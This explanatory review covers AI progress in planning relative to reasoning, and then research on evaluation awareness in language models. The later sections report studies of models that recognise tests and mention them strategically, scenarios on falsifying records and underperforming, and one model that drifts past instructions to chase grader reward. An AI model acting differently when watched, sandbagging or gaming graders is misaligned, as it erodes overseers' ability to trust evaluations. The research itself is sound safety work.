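Few developers of frontier models release training checkpoints, so outsiders mostly have to compare each finished model with earlier ones. By that comparison, planning came later. Models reached gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics in 2025, but in March 2026 the best models could barely get started on puzzle games that ordinary people finish in minutes. By the end of 2026, most of that gap had closed.

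### From olympiad problems to open ones

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. FrontierMath is a harder set of problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When it launched in November 2024, no model solved even 2% of the problems. In Epoch's own test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved about 10%.

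Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had expected only 32% by the end of that year. By then models were also solving open problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks.

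All of this is narrow-domain reasoning, on problems that come with everything the solver needs to know.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

ARC-AGI-3 withholds most of that information. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of turn-based games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to experiment to learn how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there, changing the plan when a move does something unexpected. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

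The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so facts learned from text are of little use. They also tried to make every game new, and treated two games as too similar if one short program could solve both. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. The claim that people can solve all the games therefore does not mean that a typical person could solve them all.

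The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the level earns

(h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. The baseline is a middling result among the people who finished the level, such as third place out of five. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish earns nothing.

This score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as whether it finishes, so it is hard to compare with a mathematics score. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score only 63%, and one that needed twice as many would score 25%. The testers stop a model at about five times the human baseline, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4%. At launch the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they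 must have left nearly all the levels unfinished.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing general planning as defined here, because the settings are unfamiliar and the player has to revise its plans. But it tests planning only over short periods, since most games take a person a few minutes. The games also don't change while the player thinks, and they involve no other people. Because the test combines planning with exploring and working out the rules, a low score doesn't show which of these the model failed at.

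Scores rose slowly for three months and then very fast:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | |
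| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The June figure comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the September figures come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The scores for the later models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79%, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.

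### How long was the lag?

The gap between reasoning and planning was clearest in GPT-5.6 Sol. By July 2026, the model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics but scored under 8% on puzzle games designed to be easy for people. OpenAI called the result puzzling.

Measuring the lag in months requires choosing a passing score for each ability, and the result depends heavily on the scores chosen.

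| Reasoning milestone | Planning milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath above 5%, by April 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 above 5% on the standard setup, by July 2026 | About 15 months |
| FrontierMath above 90%, by September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 above 90% on the standard setup, not reached by early December 2026 | At least 3 months |
| FrontierMath above 90%, by September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 above 90% with earlier reasoning kept, September 2026 | Little or none |
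| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 at about human efficiency with earlier reasoning kept, September 2026 | About 14 months |

So raising the threshold from 5% to 90% cuts the lag from over a year to between zero and a few months. The dates are also rough because they record when somebody published a score, and a model may have passed 90% on FrontierMath some time before September.

Measuring from each benchmark's launch can even reverse the order. Scores on FrontierMath took about 22 months to pass 90%, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 took a little over five, if one accepts the more generous setup. ARC-AGI-3 was built in 2025 and 2026 to measure what current AI still lacked, so it was bound to make planning look late. A planning test written in 2024 to be only slightly too hard for that year's models would probably have shown a shorter lag.

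Only a comparison by human difficulty makes the gap between reasoning and planning look large whatever thresholds are used. Most professional mathematicians cannot solve FrontierMath problems outside their own specialities, while volunteers with no training finished every ARC-AGI-3 game. A person who could solve the FrontierMath problems could almost certainly finish the games too. Yet for more than a year, AI models did better on FrontierMath than on ARC-AGI-3.

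### Planning or memory?

Part of the lag came from how the testers ran the models. ARC Prize's standard harness, or scaffold, carries forward only the notes a model writes down and discards the rest of its reasoning after each turn. The "provider adapter" harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI made these two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's score tripled. With the changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A model that forgets why it made its last move will explore the same area again, even if it can plan well.

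The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws a stronger conclusion from the gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. But better memory can't be the main reason Astra outscored Sol, because Sol had it too. Tripling Sol's verified score would give only about 23%, or 40% on the easier public games. Astra scored above 98% with the same kind of help, so most of the difference must come from the models.

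ARC Prize also ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning before each move, and the results separate thinking from remembering rather well:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised Astra's score by 24 points when the model lost its earlier reasoning, but made no visible difference when it kept it. Presumably, Astra used the extra reasoning to work out again what it had lost. In the standard setup, the maximum reasoning setting also cost less than medium, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer actions to finish.

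The ARC Prize Foundation has good reasons to distrust harnesses in general, because their results can measure the ingenuity of whoever wrote the harness. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

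The adapter contains no advice about the games, so that objection doesn't apply to it. The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter gives a better measure of whether a model can plan. A model that lacks only two settings doesn't count as non-agentic, just as a chatbot that lacks only tools doesn't.

Some harnesses do much more than restore memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and then use it to plan. With unchanged models, Schema scored 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% using GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the team's own figures, and they are generous because the public games are easier and the team reran any game that first scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, keeping the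 better result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar score with a minimal harness that developers already use in production. The model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 30% without the harness, according to Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026).

Even after a discount, Schema's scores suggest that the models of July 2026 could carry out most of the steps of planning when a scaffold organised the work, but did not usually organise it themselves. Astra seems to do so. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play, without being told to. This resembles a prediction in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best harness ideas would be built into models. Step-by-step reasoning had followed that course, since outsiders first drew it out of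 models with prompts and OpenAI later built it into o1.

### "They can reason but they can't act"

In mid-2025 many people thought that language models knew a lot and reasoned tolerably but were hopeless at doing things. For example, Anthropic had let Claude run a small shop in its office, and Claude sold goods at a loss. Models playing Pokémon wandered in circles for days. Some sceptics said they would change their minds if an AI could finish realistic software tasks of eight to sixteen hours. Others answered that nobody had yet trained models seriously on such work. Reinforcement learning with tools had begun to succeed only in late 2024, so they thought the models of 2026 would be the first fair test.

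The sceptics described the models of 2025 quite accurately but predicted later progress badly. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours on software tasks. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 98 hours, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 59 minutes a year earlier, so the central estimate had doubled about every three months. Models also improved at games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, and Strands Agents notes that Claude Fable 5 did so with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen.

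Later models have completed even longer tasks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists three working electronic devices designed from scratch and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. The proof is a poor test of *general* planning because a proof checker gives instant, reliable feedback at every step. The Remote Labor Index is a better test because it uses real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Mowshowitz calls Fable 5.2's improvement on the index large and takes it as evidence that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

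The remaining scepticism is narrower. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, found Astra impressive but expected it to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and to perform best where answers are easy to verify. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence at computer work, but says it still falls well behind people in some areas.

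Some of the difficulty has shifted from reaching a goal to understanding which goal the user has in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted, and that it drifts beyond its instructions and aims for whatever an automatic grader would reward. Astra can infer the goal of a game nobody has explained, but a game confirms a correct guess by letting the player through to the next level. A vague request from a colleague provides no such confirmation. However, in tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Mowshowitz quotes, Astra did four times better than any earlier model on a measure of alignment, partly because it asked for permission before acting.

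### Blocks and vending machines

PlanBench, an older test, uses classical planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, on these problems. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems, compared with 62.6% for the best conventional language model. When they disguised the problems by replacing words like "stack" with unrelated ones, o1-preview's score fell to 52.8%, even though the logic was the same. Conventional models had solved almost none of the disguised problems.

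Training for reasoning therefore seems to have come with a big improvement in planning as early as 2024. But on longer problems, which needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only about 24%. Compounding errors can't account for a drop that steep. If the short problems took ten moves on average and the long ones thirty, 97.8% reliability over ten moves would compound to 0.978³, or about 94%, over thirty. Finding a long plan must be harder than finding several short ones in a row, probably because the number of possible routes grows so quickly.

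In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier LLMs*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Its performance still dropped when the problems were disguised, though less than that of earlier models. But a PlanBench problem lists every available action and its effects in advance, and nothing goes wrong while the plan is carried out, so solving one is closer to narrow-domain reasoning than to running an office.

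Vending-Bench adds time and uncertainty. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for many months. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. No single step was difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, more than the $844 that one person made in a single attempt. Yet every model failed in some runs. An agent would misread a delivery date, try to stock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived, and then behave increasingly strangely, and it rarely recovered.

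The collapses didn't usually happen when the model's memory filled up, so forgetting doesn't explain them. These models could plan a business well enough to beat a casual human player but couldn't reliably recover from a surprise, which is the part of general planning that self-contained problems leave out. In a harder version from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 over a simulated year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000, so a profitable model could still be far from planning well. Real businesses are harder still. The site that published Faisal's article also reported in December 2026 that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that all of them lost money, though few human founders would be in profit after three days either.

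*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) made the broadest comparison of this kind, estimating time horizons on nine sets of tasks. The best models had horizons of roughly one to a few hours for competition mathematics, science questions and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, but were growing at a similar rate.

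If horizons double every four months, a 40-fold gap corresponds to a lag of log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 doublings, or 21 months, and a 100-fold gap to 27 months. Both lags are longer than any in the table above. However, these models were poor at reading screens, so the gap may have more to do with vision than with planning. Programming tasks also require a good deal of planning, yet their horizons were in the same range as those for mathematics. METR's results therefore look more like a division between text and everything else than one between reasoning and acting.

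### Are they two abilities or one?

If reasoning and planning were separate abilities, some models should be unusually good at one and poor at the other. Statisticians look for such patterns with factor analysis and related methods, which describe many test scores using a few underlying quantities. With two quantities, the score of model i on test j is roughly

score(i, j) ≈ mⱼ + aⱼgᵢ + bⱼsᵢ

where mⱼ is the average score on the test, gᵢ is the model's general ability, sᵢ is a second trait, and aⱼ and bⱼ measure how strongly the test depends on each.

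Epoch AI applied this kind of analysis to its collection of benchmark scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). One general quantity accounted for most of the differences between models. A second, much smaller one separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models stood out at the agentic end, which is why the title calls this second quantity "Claudiness".

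Older studies found similar structure in less capable models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three related factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. None of the tasks required a model to act, so a planning factor could not have appeared. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is more directly relevant because it showed that scores on simpler tests that involved no acting could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents.

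These results favour the "both together" answer, but less than they seem to, because strong correlations across model generations can't rule out a lag. If every model's planning score equalled the reasoning score of the model released a year before it, and both scores rose by ten points a year, the correlation between them would be exactly 1. A factor analysis would also find a single ability, even though planning was always a year behind.

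The second factor is more informative because general progress doesn't produce it. If companies can build models of similar overall strength that lean towards either agentic work or mathematics, some of the gap depends on what they choose to train for. Anthropic put particular effort into coding agents during this period. But the factor is small, which suggests that training choices can separate the two skills only so far, and no company has released a frontier model that is excellent at agentic work but bad at reasoning.

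### What closed the gap?

Longer reasoning, training on agentic tasks and better scaffolds all came at the same time, and companies disclose little about how they train their models. The Astra results at least show how the scaffold and the model each contributed. Restoring the model's memory raised the score by about 37 points in September 2026, but a similar change in July had helped GPT-5.6 Sol far less.

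A cleaner question is whether training on mathematics alone makes a model plan better. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, science, coding, planning questions and ordinary instructions. Most models that improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other areas.

To find out why, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, only on mathematics. Some versions learned by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The versions trained by imitation often lost general ability, while those trained by reinforcement learning improved at mathematics and generalised well to other kinds of task. The training method therefore mattered more than the subject. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens approaches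 the model already uses, whereas imitation trains it to copy a different style and overwrites other things it has learned.

This is some of the best evidence that practice at reasoning can improve planning, and it fits o1-preview's jump on PlanBench. But the planning test consisted of questions about planning problems, such as which actions are possible in a given situation, so the model never had to act, discover a rule or cope with a failed step. The experiment also used only one small open model, so it can't show how much of Astra's ability came from mathematics.

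Direct training on agentic tasks more likely caused the rest, if only because companies began spending heavily on it just before the gap closed. *ARC-AGI-3* proposes that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. A puzzle game meets the second condition because it reports every win, so a developer could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them.

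The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, which used static grids. Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by the correct code numbers while solving one, though nobody had given it the code. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are designed to differ from the public ones to make this harder, and the official leaderboard is meant for systems without special preparation. Still, if part of the rise from 0.5% to over 60% in six months came from practice on similar games, the scores would overstate how well the models plan elsewhere.

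The foundation's 2026 competition adds to that doubt. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the standard setup, though the comparison isn't strict because the contest used a different set of hidden games. Specialists working on one kind of game seem able to match a frontier model there without its command of mathematics. Performance outside games is harder to explain away, and Anthropic's report of substantial advances in controlling physical robots is a promising sign. The company, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do.

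## When does situational awareness appear?

In 2023 researchers could only guess when language models would gain usable knowledge of their own situation. Under the full definition in *Taken out of context*, a model must recognise whether it is being trained, tested or deployed, know in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like it, and connect all of this to itself. For the last condition, the paper gives the example of Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading an article that says Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He doesn't look for the medicine because he doesn't know the article is about him. Similarly, a model could know a lot about how developers test language models but fail to apply it to its current conversation.

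The paper described two ways a model might gain this knowledge. Pretraining text includes research papers, code and tweets about language models, so a model that builds a detailed picture of the world might eventually work out its own place in it. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, not for making true statements about itself. Later training does reward such statements, but it uses far less data, and it was unclear how much new knowledge a model could gain from it. The paper left open which stage would matter more, and suggested that awareness gained in later training might be easier to control.

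Its experiments tested one ingredient of situational awareness, the ability to act on a fact from training that the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which is made by Latent AI and answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. To answer in German, a model had to link two facts from its training without writing out any steps. Models failed after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers included 300 paraphrases of each description, models could use single facts and sometimes link two, and larger models did better. If situational awareness needs this skill, it can't come before all reasoning.

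Olmo 3's public checkpoints have since made it possible to look for awareness stage by stage.

### What a probe finds at each stage

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, checked whether Olmo 3's activations differ between tests and real use. They compared the base model with the versions after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning, at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

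They began with 16 pairs of prompts that matched except for their framing. One version of a pair might open with "You are talking to a real user:" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer they averaged the difference in activations at the last token:

v = (1/16) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ comes from the real-use version of pair i and aᵢ⁻ from the test version. The result is a direction in the space of activations. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction, and a higher score means the prompt looks more like real use. The score is a weighted sum of activations, so this is a linear probe.

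They judged the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. A probe that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. If three real prompts score 5, 3 and 2, and three test prompts score 4, 1 and 0, the real prompt scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

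The researchers tried the probe on real conversations with ChatGPT and on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. The probe could already tell the two apart in the base model, did much better after SFT, and then stayed about the same. The direction was almost identical after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity with the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one.

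It is less certain that the base model represents tests as such. MASK prompts press a model to assert something false, which ordinary users rarely do, so the probe may partly be detecting differences in content. The researchers use matched pairs to control for this when they build the probe, but not when they evaluate it.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that prompt format can account for much of a model's apparent ability to tell tests from real use. They asked open models directly whether prompts came from tests or real use, then repeated the experiment with format and purpose varied separately, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked casual. AUROC fell to near chance for two models, from 0.676 to 0.508 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.644 to 0.491 for Llama 3.1 8B, because they had mostly been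 recognising exam formatting. The best model on the controlled prompts reached only 0.622.

### Remarks about tests

A model can represent a difference without ever writing about it. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) counted how often the model's written reasoning raised the possibility that it was being tested. They sampled eight responses to each of 444 safety prompts, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

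At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of reasoning traces mentioned a test. By then the model followed the requested reasoning format 68% of the time, up from 0% at the start, so it was writing plenty of reasoning in which it could have mentioned one. The share of traces that mentioned a test rose with SFT, fell sharply with DPO, and then rose about 1.5-fold during RLVR. On the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, it rose 2 to 2.5-fold during RLVR, though from a low level.

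Much of the rise in SFT has a simple explanation. Bharadwaj and Kirk looked at 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. In the SFT data, 21% of the responses already contained remarks about being in a test. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written those responses, and Olmo learned to imitate them. If Olmo then writes that a harmful request may be a test, it may be copying a habit and not working anything out. (The data sets carry the 7-billion-parameter model's label while the reinforcement learning checkpoints come from the 32-billion one, so the match may be inexact.)

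The fall during DPO is harder to explain. In the DPO data, 8% of the preferred responses mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. That difference should push the rate up. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is well below the 21% in the SFT data. That would make sense if DPO copied the preferred responses, but it trains on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. Perhaps the preferred responses share some other feature, such as a more direct style, that makes the model less likely to mention a test, though nobody has tested this. The researchers also could not trace the later rise to its source, because Olmo's developers did not release the responses the model produced during RLVR.

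Heidari and colleagues found no comparable fall at DPO. Their main result concerns the probe, however, and DPO can change what a model writes while leaving its representation of tests alone. They also counted remarks, using 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each version of the model:

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B, responses with any sign of awareness | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
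| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The smaller model shows the fall that Bharadwaj and Kirk reported. The larger one seems to show a slight rise, from 3.4% to 3.8%, but with samples of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

The prompts probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. DPO had replaced examples rich in such remarks with examples that had fewer, specifically on safety prompts, so the effect should be strongest on harmful requests like those Bharadwaj and Kirk used. MASK tests honesty instead. Heidari and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which would miss remarks late in a long chain of reasoning, and they told their judge to pick the lower category when unsure.

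### Having information and reporting it

The probe's scores also hardly predict which prompts will produce a remark. In all six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the correlation between how test-like the probe rated a prompt and how likely the prompt was to produce a remark was below 0.19. Yet when the researchers pushed activations towards the test end of the probe's direction, remarks usually became more common. This effect grew with each stage of training only in the 7-billion-parameter model, though the researchers describe the growth without that qualification. In the larger model, the effect was strongest at the base stage, shrank after SFT, and partly recovered by the end of training.

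An experiment on a different kind of self-knowledge shows how training can separate the information a model has from what it reports. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed models' activations while the models read a sentence. They either set random activations to zero (dropout, which some developers use during training) or added random noise. They then showed each model two sentences and asked which one the disturbance had affected. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached about 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100%.

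Olmo 3.1 32B gained this ability late in pretraining. Its accuracy stayed near chance until the last checkpoints, well after it could answer simple questions about what the sentences said. The researchers had set the strength of the disturbance to suit the finished model, so they may have missed a weaker form of the ability earlier. Still, in this run, simple comprehension came before access to information about the model's own processing.

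The base model could pick out the disturbed sentence from a pair, but it answered at chance when shown one sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. It began answering "yes" more often for stronger disturbances only after SFT. After DPO it answered "yes" less often, and the drop was even larger on questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads.

Psychologists have a standard way to describe such a change. Sensitivity is how well someone tells two cases apart, and the criterion is how strong the evidence must be before they say yes. One measure of sensitivity is

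d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a model says yes to 84% of disturbed sentences and 16% of undisturbed ones. Its d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If further training lowers those rates to 50% and 2.3%, its d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2. The model says yes much less often and is exactly as good at telling the cases apart.

Fornasiere and colleagues concluded that DPO raised Olmo's criterion without lowering its sensitivity. A higher criterion would also explain why remarks about tests became less frequent at DPO while the probe did equally well. This is an analogy, though, because nobody has run the same analysis on those remarks.

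### Recognising its own writing

A model with situational awareness should be able to distinguish text it wrote from text it was given. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this using entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a model's next-token predictions. For Llama 3.1 70B, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses, which is near certainty, and 1.74 nats on web text, roughly equivalent to a choice among six equally likely tokens.

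Since web text differs from chat in many ways, the researchers had five models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The base version of Llama did not have its lowest entropy on the finished model's answers.

In Olmo 3 32B, the effect was essentially absent before post-training. After SFT, it appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. DPO extended it to text in other positions, and RLVR made it larger. Calling this "recognition" may overstate it. Training on the assistant's responses makes a model more confident about such text, and each predictable token makes it more confident about the next. The researchers suggest that this feedback could produce much of the effect.

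Together, the studies of Olmo 3 and 3.1 give the following order:

| Ability | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations separate tests from real chats | Above chance | Better | About the same | About the same |
| Picks out a disturbed sentence from a pair | Above chance | Over 95% | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Reports that someone disturbed a single sentence | At chance | More often when the disturbance is strong | Less willing | Slightly less willing |
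| Mentions tests in its reasoning on safety prompts | About 1% | Higher | Lower | Higher again |
| Is more certain when reading its own text | No | In the assistant's turn | Anywhere | By a wider margin |

Both routes in the 2023 paper therefore seem to matter. Pretraining supplies information that could support situational awareness, and post-training largely determines whether the model reports it.

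### Reinforcement learning without alignment tests

Olmo's SFT data contained remarks for the model to copy. A training run at OpenAI shows that such remarks can also become more common without new examples to imitate. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. This part aimed only to improve capabilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tasks, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

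The researchers gave successive checkpoints a set of alignment tests. The share of responses that identified the scenario as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero, so the model wasn't just mentioning alignment tests everywhere. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise either, since in one scenario remarks about grading or oversight became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning barely changed.

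In another scenario, the model was explicitly told that it was being evaluated. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block the model's release, and in the other, scoring below it would. The model mentioned the evaluation more often as training progressed only in the first version. It had the same information in both, so how often the model mentions the evaluation depends on whether that information is useful as well as on whether the model has it.

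Later training changed the rates in different directions. Between the end of this stage and the model's release, the share of responses with remarks about grading or oversight fell from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task and from 54.9% to 2.7% in a scenario about falsifying records, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a scenario that gave the model a reason to underperform. The researchers don't yet know whether the large fall in the records scenario reflects a change in the model's reasons for acting or only in what it writes down. Such remarks are rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed them in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses and 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations, and the model did not recognise that it was in real use in any of those cases.

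OpenAI saw increases similar to o3's in more recent training runs, and *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's finding that stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over training. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and adds that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words.

By September 2026, some of this awareness was present before reinforcement learning started, so reinforcement learning can't have created it. Fornasiere and colleagues quote another Anthropic system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports that most long coding episodes were already "grader aware" at the start of that stage. The awareness more likely came from pretraining text, which now includes years of writing about AI tests, and from examples written by earlier models. Reinforcement learning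 may still give a model more use for the knowledge, especially if it teaches the model to seek reward.

### Do larger models recognise tests better?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, proposed a simple law. They built linear probes for models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on 400 questions from a standard data set on situational awareness. They measured how far the best layer's AUROC lay from 0.5, and found that this distance grew roughly as a power of model size:

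|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ c·Nᵏ

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are positive constants. The law can't hold indefinitely, because the left side can never exceed 0.5. It is therefore a poor tool for forecasting much larger models, which is one of the uses its authors propose.

The evidence for it is also thin. The paper reports 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family, five of them Gemma 3 models. The researchers left Qwen out of the main analysis because its results were anomalous, and suggested that Qwen might have been trained on test data. In their appendix, awareness in Qwen did not increase with model size.

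Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same 400 questions but included Qwen again and tested more model sizes within a family. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
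| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

With 400 questions, small differences such as that between 0.754 and 0.730 could be chance, but the steady decline in Gemma 2 is too large to dismiss as chance. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest probe score, 0.873, but did no better than chance when asked. Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorised the questions, which weakens the case for excluding it.

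He complains that the power law rests on one or two sizes per family. That is fair for Llama, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS, but Chaudhary and colleagues had five sizes of Gemma 3. The two studies also cover different generations of Gemma and Llama, so both sets of measurements could be right. In that case, the power law holds in some families and reverses in others, so it isn't a general law of size.

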